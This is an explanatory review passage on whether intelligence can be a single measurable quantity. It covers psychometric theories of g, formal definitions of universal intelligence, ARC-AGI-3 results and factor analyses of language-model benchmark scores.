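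Nobody has settled how many broad abilities there are. Major points out that testing a model with ten broad abilities would take at least 30 tests, while published studies cover four or five on average. A rival model has only three: verbal ability, perceptual ability and the mental rotation of images. Conway and colleagues add that the CHC model describes how test scores correlate and is not a theory of what happens in the mind. The CHC model therefore offers a starting list for a family of metrics, but the list could change.

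### Thomson's counterexample

Kovacs and Conway (2019) note that a general factor follows mathematically whenever the correlations between tests are all positive. Finding one therefore restates that pattern, called the positive manifold, and does not show whether a general ability causes it.

The British psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed in 1916 how the pattern could arise without any general ability. Suppose the mind has 1,000 independent elements, so that being strong in one says nothing about being strong in another. Test A draws on 400 of them at random and test B on 600, and a person's score is the sum of the elements used. About 240 elements will serve both tests, because B uses 60% of everything, including 60% of A's 400. If all the elements vary equally, the correlation is

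r = 240 / √(400 × 600) = 0.49

This is also √(0.4 × 0.6), and the same rule holds for any pair of tests. A third test that uses half the elements will correlate at about 0.45 with A and 0.55 with B. Each test's loading is the square root of the share of elements it uses. Any number of such tests will therefore fit a single factor, apart from sampling error, even though no element is used in every test except by chance.

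The example also changes what Johnson's results mean. Two large batteries built from these elements would have general factors that correlate perfectly, because both would estimate the total strength of a person's elements. Agreement between batteries is therefore evidence against the view that g depends on the choice of tests, but it doesn't show whether g has a single cause or a great many small ones.

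This total is a general ability in the sense that it summarises the person, as a defender of g could point out. But it would not be a cause of their performance, since the only way to raise it would be to strengthen particular elements, and two people could have the same total with hardly any strengths in common.

Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues recount more specific objections by Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). Repeating digits forwards and backwards should use nearly the same elements, but the two correlate only modestly. Searching a display and searching one's memory seem unrelated, yet they correlate highly. Some very narrow tests also load highly on g, although they should draw on few elements. Another weakness is that random sampling produces a single factor with no broad abilities beneath it. Thomson's model never identified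 the elements and so gave researchers little to look for, which is why it is best taken as a proof that inferring an ability from a factor can be a mistake.

### Abilities that help one another grow

According to mutualism, the positive manifold emerges during development because cognitive abilities help one another grow. Van der Maas and colleagues compare the mind to a lake, where the water, plants and fish may all be in good condition because each supports the others. Similarly, a child with a better short-term memory can develop better strategies for solving problems, and those strategies make memory more efficient.

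Their model starts with a set of abilities that are all low and unrelated. Each ability x grows at its own speed a towards a limit K, which stands for resources such as the brain tissue available to it. Each also receives a boost from the others, with a weight M for each link:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

The left side is the rate at which ability i grows. The first term on the right slows to zero as the ability reaches its limit, and the second adds help from all the other abilities j. Growth stops when

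xᵢ = Kᵢ + Σ Mᵢⱼxⱼ

so an adult's ability equals its own resource plus what the other abilities contribute.

Van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with 16 abilities each and made all the resources independent. The abilities did not correlate without links between them, but when every link had a weight of 0.05, the correlations rose to about 0.5 and a single factor fitted the data well. The abilities correlated because the links let each resource raise all of them. According to the model's equations, with these weights an extra unit of resource for memory raises memory by 1.14 units and each of the other 15 abilities by 0.19. When links were stronger within four groups of abilities than between them, the model also produced broad abilities beneath the general factor, as in the CHC hierarchy.

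Two simulated people can thus have the same overall score, one because of good memory resources and the other because of good language resources. On the single-cause view, people with the same g have the same amount of one underlying thing. Van der Maas and colleagues see the failure to find an agreed biological basis for g as support for models that don't assume one.

The mutualism model is sensitive to its settings. With resources averaging 3, a link weight of 0.05 gives a final ability of 12, but a weight of 0.065 gives 120, and above about 0.067 growth never stops. Van der Maas and colleagues mention later work in which a little random disturbance prevents this endless growth. In some cases, mutualism and a single-factor model imply exactly the same correlations, so researchers cannot always distinguish them using test scores collected at one time.

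Repeated testing can better distinguish mutualism from a single common cause, because mutualism predicts that people who are ahead in one ability will later gain more in another. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence*, Kievit and colleagues (2017) studied 785 people aged 14 to 25, of whom 566 took the tests twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies improved more at reasoning puzzles, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A mutualism model fitted these changes better than a single-cause model or one in which reasoning helps vocabulary grow but not the reverse. In *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019) found the same two-way pattern in 227 children aged 6 to 8. In their simulations, when another model was true,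 data of this kind almost always favoured that model.

These are the most direct results in mutualism's favour, but they cover only two abilities and are observational. Pupils with large vocabularies could come to reason better because they attend a good school, without one ability causing the other. An experiment that taught vocabulary to a random half of a group and then tracked everyone's reasoning would be more convincing. The results also do not show that mutual help produces the whole positive manifold, since it could instead amplify correlations that have another source.

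Defenders of g can also reply with genetic evidence. Jensen found that the tests with the highest loadings on g tend to be the most heritable, meaning that genetic differences account for more of the variation in their scores. The mutualism model does not reproduce this pattern if its resources are independent. Van der Maas and colleagues could reproduce it only by adding weak positive correlations between the genetic influences on different abilities, and they acknowledge that correlated resources undermine the idea of the model.

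### A shared bottleneck

Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016) updates Thomson's idea with research on working memory, which keeps information available while a person is busy with something else. Tests of working memory, such as reading several sentences aloud while remembering the last word of each, predict reasoning better than tests that only require memorising words. Kovacs and Conway attribute the difference to executive processes, which keep attention on the goal and resist distraction.

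According to the theory, every test item needs some executive processes and some that are specific to its content, such as verbal or spatial ones. Different tests use overlapping sets of executive processes, but no process has to appear in all of them. For example, given three independent processes, P, Q and R, one test might use P and Q, another Q and R, and a third P and R. Each test shares one of its two processes with each of the others, so every pair correlates at 0.5. One factor fits all three tests perfectly, even though no process is used in all three.

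The theory also differs from Thomson's in how processes combine. In his model a strong element can make up for a weak one, but in process overlap theory a large vocabulary cannot make up for losing track of the question. The chance of solving an item is therefore the chance that the executive part succeeds multiplied by the chance that the specific part does. For someone whose specific part (here, verbal) succeeds 80% of the time, improving the executive part from 95% to 99% raises the chance of solving an item only from 76% to 79%, while improving it from 30% to 50% raises that chance from 24% to 40%.

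Executive processes therefore act as a bottleneck, mainly for people who are weak in them. This explains why more complex tasks tend to load more highly on g, and why a person's worst performances on a task predict g better than their best ones.

Conway and colleagues checked that the theory could generate realistic data. They simulated 1,000 people with 200 independent processes each, 50 executive and 150 specific to reasoning, verbal or spatial content. Items on verbal and spatial tests used an average of 6 executive and 14 specific processes, while items on reasoning tests used 14 executive and 6 specific. Across 200 runs, a model with three broad abilities and a general factor fitted the scores well. Three separate executive measures together accounted for 48% of the variation in the general factor.

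Studies of real people have not yet shown that last result. Conway and colleagues reanalysed three earlier studies, with 1,422 participants in all, and found that only one type of executive measure had its own link to general intelligence. They mainly blame methodological problems in the studies, since executive tasks are known to be unreliable measures of individual differences. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* (Frischkorn and von Bastian, 2021) looked for general executive factors in another data set and found that they reflected processing speed, which some psychologists have long proposed as the single source of g.

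*Fluid Intelligence Is (Much) More than Working Memory Capacity* describes an experiment that is more favourable to the theory. People did worse on difficult reasoning puzzles when a second task occupied their executive processes, but not when it occupied only their memory for sounds or for images. This supports the claim that executive processes limit reasoning. It does not show that there are several independent executive processes, which is the claim that distinguishes the theory from g.

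### What brain damage reveals

Brain injuries can remove one ability and spare others. After surgeons removed parts of his temporal lobes in 1953, Henry Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events, yet he still scored above average on an IQ test. The score accurately summarised the tests he took but did not reflect his severe memory loss.

Jensen and Eysenck cited selective damage of this kind as evidence against Thomson's model. If every test draws on elements at random from the whole mind, destroying a tenth of the elements should lower performance on every test by about the same proportion. This argument refutes the purely random version of the model, but it is weaker against process overlap theory, in which damage to verbal processes should mainly affect verbal tests.

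A single general cause can also coexist with selective deficits, because Spearman's scheme always included specific abilities that might fail on their own. Damage that affects many tests at once is more informative. Kovacs and Conway point out that people with low fluid reasoning lose track of a task's goal much as patients with prefrontal damage do. Both theories can accommodate this, since some researchers place g in the prefrontal cortex. But damage to a single general ability should lower scores on each test in proportion to its loading on g, whereas if there are several executive processes, injuries to different parts of the system should lower scores on different groups of tests.

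In the 16-ability simulation of mutualism, permanently removing one ability would reduce each of the others from 12 to 10, because they would lose its support. If abilities support each other only while they are growing, an injury that damages one ability should also lower the others in childhood but not in adulthood. A comparison would have to allow for young brains' greater capacity to reorganise, which could hide the difference.

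### Stronger correlations at lower ability

In the simplest factor model, a test has the same loading for everyone. Process overlap theory instead predicts that test scores correlate more strongly among people of low ability than among people of high ability, because weak executive processes limit low-ability people's performance on all the tests.

The evidence that test scores correlate less strongly among able people has grown stronger. In 2006, van der Maas and colleagues wrote that nobody had replicated the effect consistently. Kovacs and Conway treat it as established, citing a 2017 meta-analysis by Blum and Holling and another study from the same year. They also report that the effect is stronger for working memory than for simple memorising, as their theory predicts. However, if a test is too easy for able people, their scores bunch together at the top, which weakens correlations even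 when nothing about their abilities has changed.

Defenders of g have long known about this pattern. Spearman himself described it and compared it to the law of diminishing returns. Later theorists have suggested that g acts as a constraint, which would make it matter most where it is lowest. A single constraint would produce the effect just as well as several, so the finding counts against the simplest factor model but not against every theory with one general cause. The pattern also means that one number describes people less well towards the top of the scale, where Kovacs and Conway think a profile of separate scores is most informative.

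Age could have provided another test. In simulations by van der Maas and colleagues, correlations between abilities grew stronger throughout development under a single cause, but rose and then fell under mutualism. However, a review of more than 50 studies found every possible pattern, and Carroll found the same number of factors at nearly every age in 12 data sets. These findings don't rule out mutualism, because raising the link weight from 0.05 to 0.065 removes the fall, but this flexibility also makes the model harder to refute.

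### General factors in animals

Researchers can run experiments on animals that would be unethical in people, such as altering a brain circuit and observing which abilities change. Animals also have no schooling or IQ tests that could make their abilities correlate. A general factor in many species would therefore suggest that the human one has a biological basis that evolved long ago.

Several studies report a single general factor. Flaim and Blaisdell (2024) built a test battery for pigeons in *Evidence for a general cognitive structure in pigeons (Columba livia)*, after earlier work had found positive correlations in mice and some other birds. But *A Modular Mind?* describes an earlier study in which one factor could not account for chimpanzees' results. That study tested chimpanzees and human children on 15 kinds of physical and social problem.

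The correlations are often weak as well. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems*, a study of pheasants, lists three earlier projects that each compared 15 pairs of tasks. The correlation was below 0.25 for 8 of the pairs in one project, 6 in another and 12 in the third. Such studies typically test fewer than 20 animals.

In their meta-analysis *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers can be misled when they wrongly apply methods that compress many measures into a few. One such method, principal components analysis, always yields a first component, even when the tasks are unrelated. For six unrelated tasks, this component should account for only 17% of the variation, but with a sample of 20 animals, chance raises the figure to around 30%. That is close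 to the 33% expected when all six tasks correlate at 0.2. Poirier and colleagues recommend analysing the separate traits directly. In their own example, they did this using information on how the animals were related, and found genetic links between abilities that compression would have hidden.

The animal evidence so far neither confirms nor rules out an ancient general ability. Even a clear common factor would need further support. *Age-related effects on a hierarchical structure of canine cognition* found a common factor in dogs but treated it as purely statistical until researchers validate it. As a first step, the study tested whether the factor was related to the dogs' tendency to explore.

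### A stable index

Van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom argue in *Intelligence Is What the Intelligence Test Measures. Seriously* that if mutualism is right and IQ is an index, looking for a gene or brain area "for g" makes as little sense as looking for one for health, and a good index might even include the number of books a person owns.

On this view, each choice of tests defines its own index, but different indices can still agree closely, as Johnson's batteries do. Two broad stock-market indices containing different shares usually rise and fall together, even though neither moves the market. Kovacs and Conway accept the near-perfect correlations between the batteries and conclude from them that a good IQ test should cover many broad abilities and report a profile alongside the total.

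The dispute is mainly about where to look for causes. Jensen, the best-known modern defender of g, allowed that it might not correspond to a single process, and those who call g an index accept that it is useful, for example in predicting how people do at school and work. But van der Maas, Kan and Borsboom expect to find the causes in components such as working memory, which may well have brain mechanisms of their own even if g has none.

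## Can intelligence be defined as one universal quantity?

The general factor summarises differences within a group of people, so it cannot provide a score for a single machine unlike anyone in the group. Some computer scientists have therefore tried to define intelligence for any agent, meaning anything that acts to reach goals. If such a definition worked, a given score would mean the same thing for a fly, a person and a chess program.

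### Reward in every environment

The best-known attempt comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. From some 70 informal definitions they distilled one: an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". To make this exact, they used the framework of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards. In each cycle the agent takes an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward. An environment can be a maze, a game of chess or anything else that a computer program could simulate. The universal intelligence of an agent π is then

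Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where the sum runs over all such environments μ, and

- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ, which is at most 1
- K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ (its algorithmic information content)
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of μ, which halves with every extra bit.

An environment with a 10-bit description therefore counts 1,024 times as much as one with a 20-bit description.

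There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they think an intelligent agent should follow Occam's razor and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits those four numbers, but gives 58 next. Agents that expect simple patterns do well in simple environments, which carry most of the weight. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for these weights.

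The formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low, as does IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it can only play chess. A basic program that records which actions have led to rewards beats both, since almost every environment has some regularity it can use. Planning ahead raises the score further. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide can rest for a small reward or climb for no reward. Sliding down then earns 16 times the reward that resting would have earned in that cycle, but an agent that looks only one step ahead never climbs. The highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every possible environment and always takes the action with the highest expected reward, but nobody could build it because its calculations are uncomputable.

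Unlike an IQ score, an agent's score does not depend on how others perform. It is still an index, because it sums rewards using chosen weights.

### Who chooses the weights

The length of the shortest program depends on the language it is written in or, in the theory, on the "reference machine" that runs it. Legg and Veness (2011) point out in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would favour environments that are easy to describe with lists. One resembling Prolog would favour environments with logical rules.

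Suppose there are only two environments, a maze and a card game. On machine 1 the maze takes 2 bits to describe and the card game takes 4, so their weights are 1/4 and 1/16. On machine 2 the lengths are swapped.

| Agent | Reward in maze | Reward in card game | Score on machine 1 | Score on machine 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.238 | 0.106 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 0.219 |

Agent A is nearly twice as intelligent as agent B on machine 1 but about half as intelligent on machine 2, although neither agent has changed.

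For many purposes the choice of machine hardly matters, because any machine can run another's programs through a fixed-length translator. If the translator takes 10 bits, the two machines' description lengths differ by at most 10 bits, which is negligible for a million-bit string. But universal intelligence uses description length as an exponent, so those 10 bits can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024.

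An agent's score can depend heavily on the choice of reference machine, as Hutter himself helped to show. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) construct an environment where the first action an ordinary AIXI would choose leads to zero reward for ever, and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the weight. On that machine AIXI scores at most 0.001, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. The machine need not be very unusual, since making every other program 10 bits longer cuts its weight to about a thousandth. Leike and Hutter also prove that any computable agent, even one that does nothing, can get arbitrarily close to the top score on some machine, and they call the measure "entirely subjective".

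Defenders can reply that nobody would choose such a machine. Legg and Hutter had already accepted that rankings can change with the machine, and expected the effect to be minor for highly capable agents if the machine is simple. Leike and Hutter agree that their own machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to identify natural machines by how easily other machines can simulate them, but the calculation had no stable solution. Requiring a short translator to some standard machine still leaves the standard to be chosen. The 2015 result therefore shows that someone has to choose the machine, because the formula alone cannot rule out unnatural ones. It doesn't show that sensible choices would rank real agents differently.

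### Estimating the score

Even with an agreed machine, nobody can calculate the score exactly, because algorithmic information content can only be estimated. Legg and Hutter compare this with randomness. Statisticians can define a random sequence and test for many particular patterns, even though nobody can check for every possible one. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) notes that the formula also works with a smaller set of environments.

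Legg and Veness estimated the score by sampling. They generated random programs in BF, a language with eight basic symbols, and used each program as an environment. A given short program comes up more often than a given long one, so the sampling supplies the weights without anyone having to calculate K. They discarded programs that ran for too long and ran each of the others with both normal and reversed rewards, so that random behaviour would score zero.

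When agents had 100,000 cycles to learn in each environment, their scores ranked as expected. Random behaviour scored lowest, several versions of a standard method called Q-learning came in the middle, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. With less time, MC-AIXI no longer scored highest, apparently because its complex model of the world takes longer to learn. The ranking therefore depended on the length of the test, which is not a factor in the original definition because it counts rewards over an unlimited future.

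Varying the number of symbols and the order of the outputs made little difference. But these were small changes to one machine, and Legg and Veness describe their evidence as a single data point. They also compared only learning algorithms whose ranking they could predict. That is a reasonable first check, but it cannot show that the scale works for very different kinds of agent.

### People against a simple algorithm

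Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, tried a similar test on people. They recruited 20 staff and PhD students from a university department and compared them with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of how well each action has worked in each situation. Both did the same exercises, in a space of three to nine connected cells. Two characters called Good and Evil moved around in repeating patterns, Good leaving rewards and Evil leaving penalties. Players had to work out which was which and collect as much reward as possible. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, which didn't reveal which character was Good. Each test had seven exercises and 350 moves. Scores could range from −1 to 1, and random play had an expected score of 0.

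People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The sample was small, but the published statistics still rule out a human lead of more than about 0.05 at the usual 95% level.

Q-learning had some advantages. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of its settings and kept the best. In a later paper, *The ANYNT Project Intelligence Test Λone*, Insa-Cabrera, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2012) add that the spaces were small enough for the algorithm's table to handle, that people could not reuse what they had learned in one exercise in the next, and that Good and Evil never reacted to the player.

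Insa-Cabrera and colleagues did not consider Q-learning very intelligent, so they concluded that the test was not general enough. One could instead conclude that people are no more intelligent than Q-learning in the universal sense. Legg and Hutter had allowed for something like this, since human brains are specialised for human senses. The scores did measure something, since they fell as the patterns became more complex, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning. But the evidence supports interpreting them as skill at exploiting short repeating patterns rather than as general intelligence, so the test lacks construct validity for comparing people with machines.

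The pilot greatly simplified the universal definition, so it doesn't refute it. However, its designers thought the problem might be that both give most of the weight to simple environments, which leave little room for building up knowledge or dealing with other agents, things people do well. If researchers reject a test because it ranks Q-learning beside people, they are relying on an idea of intelligence that they had before the test, so no formal definition can be their final authority on who is more intelligent.

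### How efficiently an agent learns

Universal intelligence measures only results. Legg and Hutter write that they do not care whether a successful agent uses a clever algorithm or an enormous table of stored answers. The AI researcher François Chollet thinks the difference is essential. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns prior knowledge and experience into skill at unfamiliar tasks.

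If two people become equally skilled at a new card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000, the first is more intelligent by Chollet's definition, provided that neither already knew a similar game. The comparison also has to account for the range of tasks and for how far the new situations differ from the practised ones, which he calls generalisation difficulty. A table of stored answers would do badly because all its skill comes from what someone put into it.

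Wang (2022), in *The Comparison and Measurement of Artificial Intelligence*, draws the same distinction with a graph of skill over time. The height of the curve is skill and its slope is the ability to learn, so a calculator that no longer changes has a high but flat curve. Wang thinks the slope is closer to what people mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), written as a dialogue, casts some doubt on this view by treating efficient learning as only one manifestation of intelligence. For example, a judge with 40 years' experience may be slow to learn a card game and still reason very well about a difficult case.

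Chollet's formal definition also draws on algorithmic information theory, so nobody can compute it exactly. It must add prior knowledge to experience, and it is hard to say how many hours of practice equal what evolution has built into a human brain. His test, ARC, avoids this problem by making every task new and assuming only basic knowledge that all people share, such as the idea of an object. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, uses interactive environments with no stated rules or goal. It scores systems on how few actions they need compared with people.

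### What ARC-AGI-3 scores mean

When the ARC-AGI-3 test appeared, people could solve all of its environments and the leading AI models scored under 1% (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). Six months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in a run that cost $26,000, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. That run used ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and lets it carry notes forward. *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the same model scored 99.9% with OpenAI's harness. In November, its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 70.3% with the standard setup and 100% with an adapted one, according to ARC Prize figures quoted by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz.

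Contest entries have also improved quickly. In the results released on 4 December, the winning entry on ARC-AGI-3 scored 72.56%, and the best entry on ARC-AGI-2 scored 91.25%, up from 24.03% a year earlier (Faisal, 2026, *ARC Prize 2026*).

These scores only partly follow Chollet's definition. Scores can differ by 30 points or more between harnesses, so each one measures a model together with its software. On his definition, any know-how engineers build into a harness counts as prior knowledge, and a fair comparison would have to account for it. Constantin's title goes too far in crediting the harness alone, though, since Astra reached 62.7% with the standard one.

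Counting actions also ignores prior experience. A person and a model that each finish a game in 40 actions get equal credit, even if the model has trained on thousands of similar games. Yet *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report written before the release of ARC-AGI-3, treats efficiency in actions as the same thing as efficiency in learning. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that even carefully built fixed puzzle sets can become open to overfitting as developers train on data aimed at them. Keeping the test tasks secret stops a model from memorising the answers, but not from practising on similar tasks. The number of actions also doesn't reflect the cost of computing. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a review of results on the ARC tests, found systems with similar accuracy whose efficiency differed more than a thousandfold.

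Critics also doubt that the tasks are broad enough. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) objects that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle, and Wang had found the original version too dependent on vision. The interactive version is broader, but an entry built for the latest contest scored about as high as a general-purpose model did on the standard setup, although the two may have faced different tasks. A high score therefore need not mean that a system can do much else.

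The rise from under 1% is still strong evidence that models have become far better at working out unfamiliar games. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, calls the result impressive but not proof of general intelligence, because nobody yet knows how robust the ability is. To test whether ARC-AGI-3 tracks learning efficiency in general, researchers could give several systems the same amount of practice at quite different skills, such as an invented language or unfamiliar software. If it does, systems with higher ARC scores should learn faster. The researchers would need systems that score well below 100%, since the test cannot distinguish between those at the top.

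### Generality in place of intelligence

Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, propose that AI researchers measure generality instead of intelligence. They show that models with higher ARC scores do not always rank higher on LMArena, which is based on users' preferences. They argue that evaluation need not assume a hidden trait called intelligence or a fixed list of tasks that reveals it. They imagine engineers building robots to play handball, badminton and polo. A robot prepared for only the first two sports will fail at polo, and an engineer who looks for a general "athletic intelligence" may find that no single quantity serves all three. Engineers can instead aim for good performance across the whole range of sports.

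Dhar and colleagues define generality as a model's expected performance on tasks drawn from a distribution Q. This is close to Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence, which is also a weighted sum of performance over tasks but derives the weights from program length. Dhar and colleagues leave Q open but ask for a diverse and representative sample. A sample that represents a hospital's work will not represent a law firm's, and the two could rank the same models differently. Leaving Q open is useful to a buyer who knows what work a model will do, but it also means that a model has a separate generality score for each Q.

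Dhar and colleagues add that an average is not enough, because one system may fail on trivial tasks and another only on the hardest, with the same average. They therefore propose a further measure, Γ, which depends on how widely a system's successes are spread over levels of difficulty:

Γ = 1/S, where S² = ∫ (h − h̄)² ψ(h) dh

Here ψ(h) is the success rate at difficulty h, and h̄ is the average difficulty at which the system succeeds. A small spread is supposed to indicate a general system, one that handles everything up to some difficulty and fails beyond it.

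Γ is misleading by itself as a measure of generality. A system that solves every task up to difficulty 10 and nothing harder has an S² of 83.3 and a Γ of 0.11. For a weaker system whose cutoff is difficulty 2, S² is 0.67 and Γ is 1.22. By this measure the weaker system is 11 times more general, although the stronger one solves all the same tasks and harder ones. Γ is meaningful only alongside a measure of how difficult a task the system can manage, so this way of replacing intelligence needs at least two numbers.

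### Is there a quantity to measure?

All these proposals assume that intelligence can be quantified. Joel Michell's doubts about psychological measurement apply here too, because ranking agents by intelligence does not show that intelligence is a quantity. His preferred method, additive conjoint measurement, requires among other things that agents rank in the same order on every task. Agents A and B fail this condition, since A does better in the maze and B in the card game. One can still average their rewards, but the average does not show how much of a single attribute each agent has.

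Legg and Hutter's definition is a weighted sum of rewards. Rewards are already numbers, so the sum is a number too, without any claim to detect a hidden attribute. Michell's objection therefore applies only if someone treats the sum as a measurement of something behind the rewards. However, the sum is only as meaningful as the weights.

Wang proposes comparing the intelligence of systems instead of measuring it as an amount. A system that is more intelligent than 80% of those it has been compared with has an "IQ" of 80 until the comparison group changes. He expects such comparisons to leave some pairs of systems unranked. Leike and Hutter prove that no agent ranks above another under a rule that requires the better agent to do at least as well in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any two agents that behave differently, one can construct an environment that rewards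 the choices of one and punishes those of the other. Even a ranking without amounts therefore requires a decision about which environments to include.

In Arnold's interview *There Is No Scale of Intelligence* (2026), the philosopher Tim Crane rejects the idea of a scale of intelligence, including one that would rank people, animals and machines together. He argues that "intelligent" is an evaluative word, like "moral" or "rational", and that intelligence has no hidden nature for scientists to discover. Someone who is poor at mathematics may have sharp insight into other people, and whether to call that person intelligent depends on the context. In his view, using "intelligence" to mean whatever IQ tests measure is a narrow stipulation.

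Legg and Hutter's best reply is that a high score on their measure would matter whatever one called it, because the agent would succeed at a great many things. Evaluative words can also rest on measurable facts. "Healthy" is evaluative, yet doctors measure blood pressure and lung capacity without first settling what health is. Crane accepts that there is a real question about which cognitive capacities people have, so his argument leaves room for metrics of particular capacities, such as memory or speed of learning.

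## Do AI benchmark scores reduce to one number?

Researchers have tested thousands of language models (AI systems that learn from large amounts of text) on the same benchmarks, so they can analyse the scores much as Spearman analysed those of schoolchildren. Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, often more consistently than people do across mental tests. But researchers have reported anything from one dominant factor to eight separate ones, partly because they used different models, benchmarks and statistical rules.

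### Three factors, then one

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) was the first factor study of language models. It analysed the results of 29 models on 27 tasks from HELM, a large collection of benchmarks whose tasks include summarising news articles and solving school mathematics problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors accounted for 82% of the variation in scores, and Burnell and colleagues named them comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next word in a text).

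The factors overlapped, with comprehension correlating at 0.51 with reasoning and at 0.43 with language modelling. But they seemed to respond differently to training. Models with instruction tuning, which is extra training in following users' requests, tended to score higher on reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) and lower on language modelling (−0.50). These differences would partly cancel out in a single total.

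The sample of 29 models was too small to establish three abilities. The three-factor model scored 0.70 on an index of fit where 1 is perfect and psychologists usually want at least 0.90. The reasoning factor also depends heavily on two successive versions of OpenAI's InstructGPT, which scored 3.58 and 3.11 standard deviations above average, while no other model exceeded 1.04. They account for 78% of the variation in the reasoning scores, so the factor may mostly reflect how OpenAI trained them. A second method, better suited to small samples, found nearly the same three groups of tasks, but it used the same models.

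In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac (2024) started with 3,862 models from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, and kept 591 after removing apparent near-duplicates. They chose 12 tests to represent four broad abilities from CHC theory: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. The average correlation between tests was 0.73. A general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation in scores, compared with the usual 40 to 50% in people.

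Ilić and Gignac did not find the four abilities they had planned to model, because the model containing them produced impossible values (negative variances). A model with only one factor also fitted badly, even though this study found a stronger general factor than the others did. The version they accepted has a general factor, a smaller factor for reading and knowledge, and three extra links between pairs of similar tests.

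The tests themselves explain some of the factor's strength. AI benchmarks often contain hundreds or thousands of questions, so their scores have less random error than most human test scores. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was only 0.63. The tests were also less varied than a good IQ battery. The two history tests correlated at 0.97, and none of the 12 covered spatial ability or short-term memory. Ilić and Gignac add that the factor could reflect what the models had already learned (achievement) rather than intelligence.

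### How many factors to keep

*From Benchmarks to Skills* (Maimon, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 60 models on 44 tasks and found eight factors, including general language understanding, specialised knowledge and graduate-level reasoning. The number of factors partly depends on the rule for deciding which ones to keep.

Factor analysis first ranks the possible dimensions by size. A dimension of size 2 accounts for as much variation as two whole tests. (Statisticians call this size an eigenvalue.) Researchers then choose among several rules:

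- Kaiser's rule keeps every dimension larger than 1, the size of a single test.
- A variance threshold adds dimensions until they cover a set share of the variation, such as 85%.
- Parallel analysis keeps the dimensions that are larger than those in random data with the same number of tests and test-takers.
- The Hull method looks for the best balance between a close fit and a small number of factors.

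Suppose 12 tests fall into three groups of four, with correlations of 0.64 within groups and 0.41 between them, as in the earlier example of a hierarchy of abilities. The first dimension has a size of 6.20, the next two have 1.28 each, and the other nine have 0.36 each. Kaiser's rule keeps three dimensions, while an 85% threshold keeps seven.

The result of parallel analysis depends on how many models were tested. With 29 models, chance alone would usually produce a second dimension larger than 1.28, so parallel analysis would tend to keep only one. With 4,000 models, chance produces nothing much above 1.1, so it would keep three. The same correlations can yield one, three or seven factors.

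The published studies differ in this way too. Burnell and colleagues used the Hull method and got three factors. Ilić and Gignac used parallel analysis, which suggested one. Maimon and colleagues combined Kaiser's rule with an 85% threshold and got eight.

Maimon and colleagues checked that their eight factors were stable. Leaving out 30% of the models at random changed the factors little. Some of the eight merged or disappeared when they extracted only six or seven factors, but all eight stayed roughly in place when they extracted nine or ten. However, the factor for social and ethical judgement is minor. Its highest loading is 0.38, so it accounts for at most about 14% of the variation in any task.

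Finding eight factors does not rule out a general one either. Maimon and colleagues required their factors to be uncorrelated, so their analysis could not produce a general factor above them. Any general ability would have to show up as part of several of the eight.

The factors were more useful for describing models than for ranking them. Two models had almost the same rating on Chatbot Arena (1322 and 1316), where users vote for the better of two answers, but quite different skill profiles. Across the 13 models with Arena ratings, the average of the eight skills had a rank correlation of 0.73 with users' preferences. A plain average of the task scores had a higher correlation, about 0.86.

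### One scale from many benchmarks

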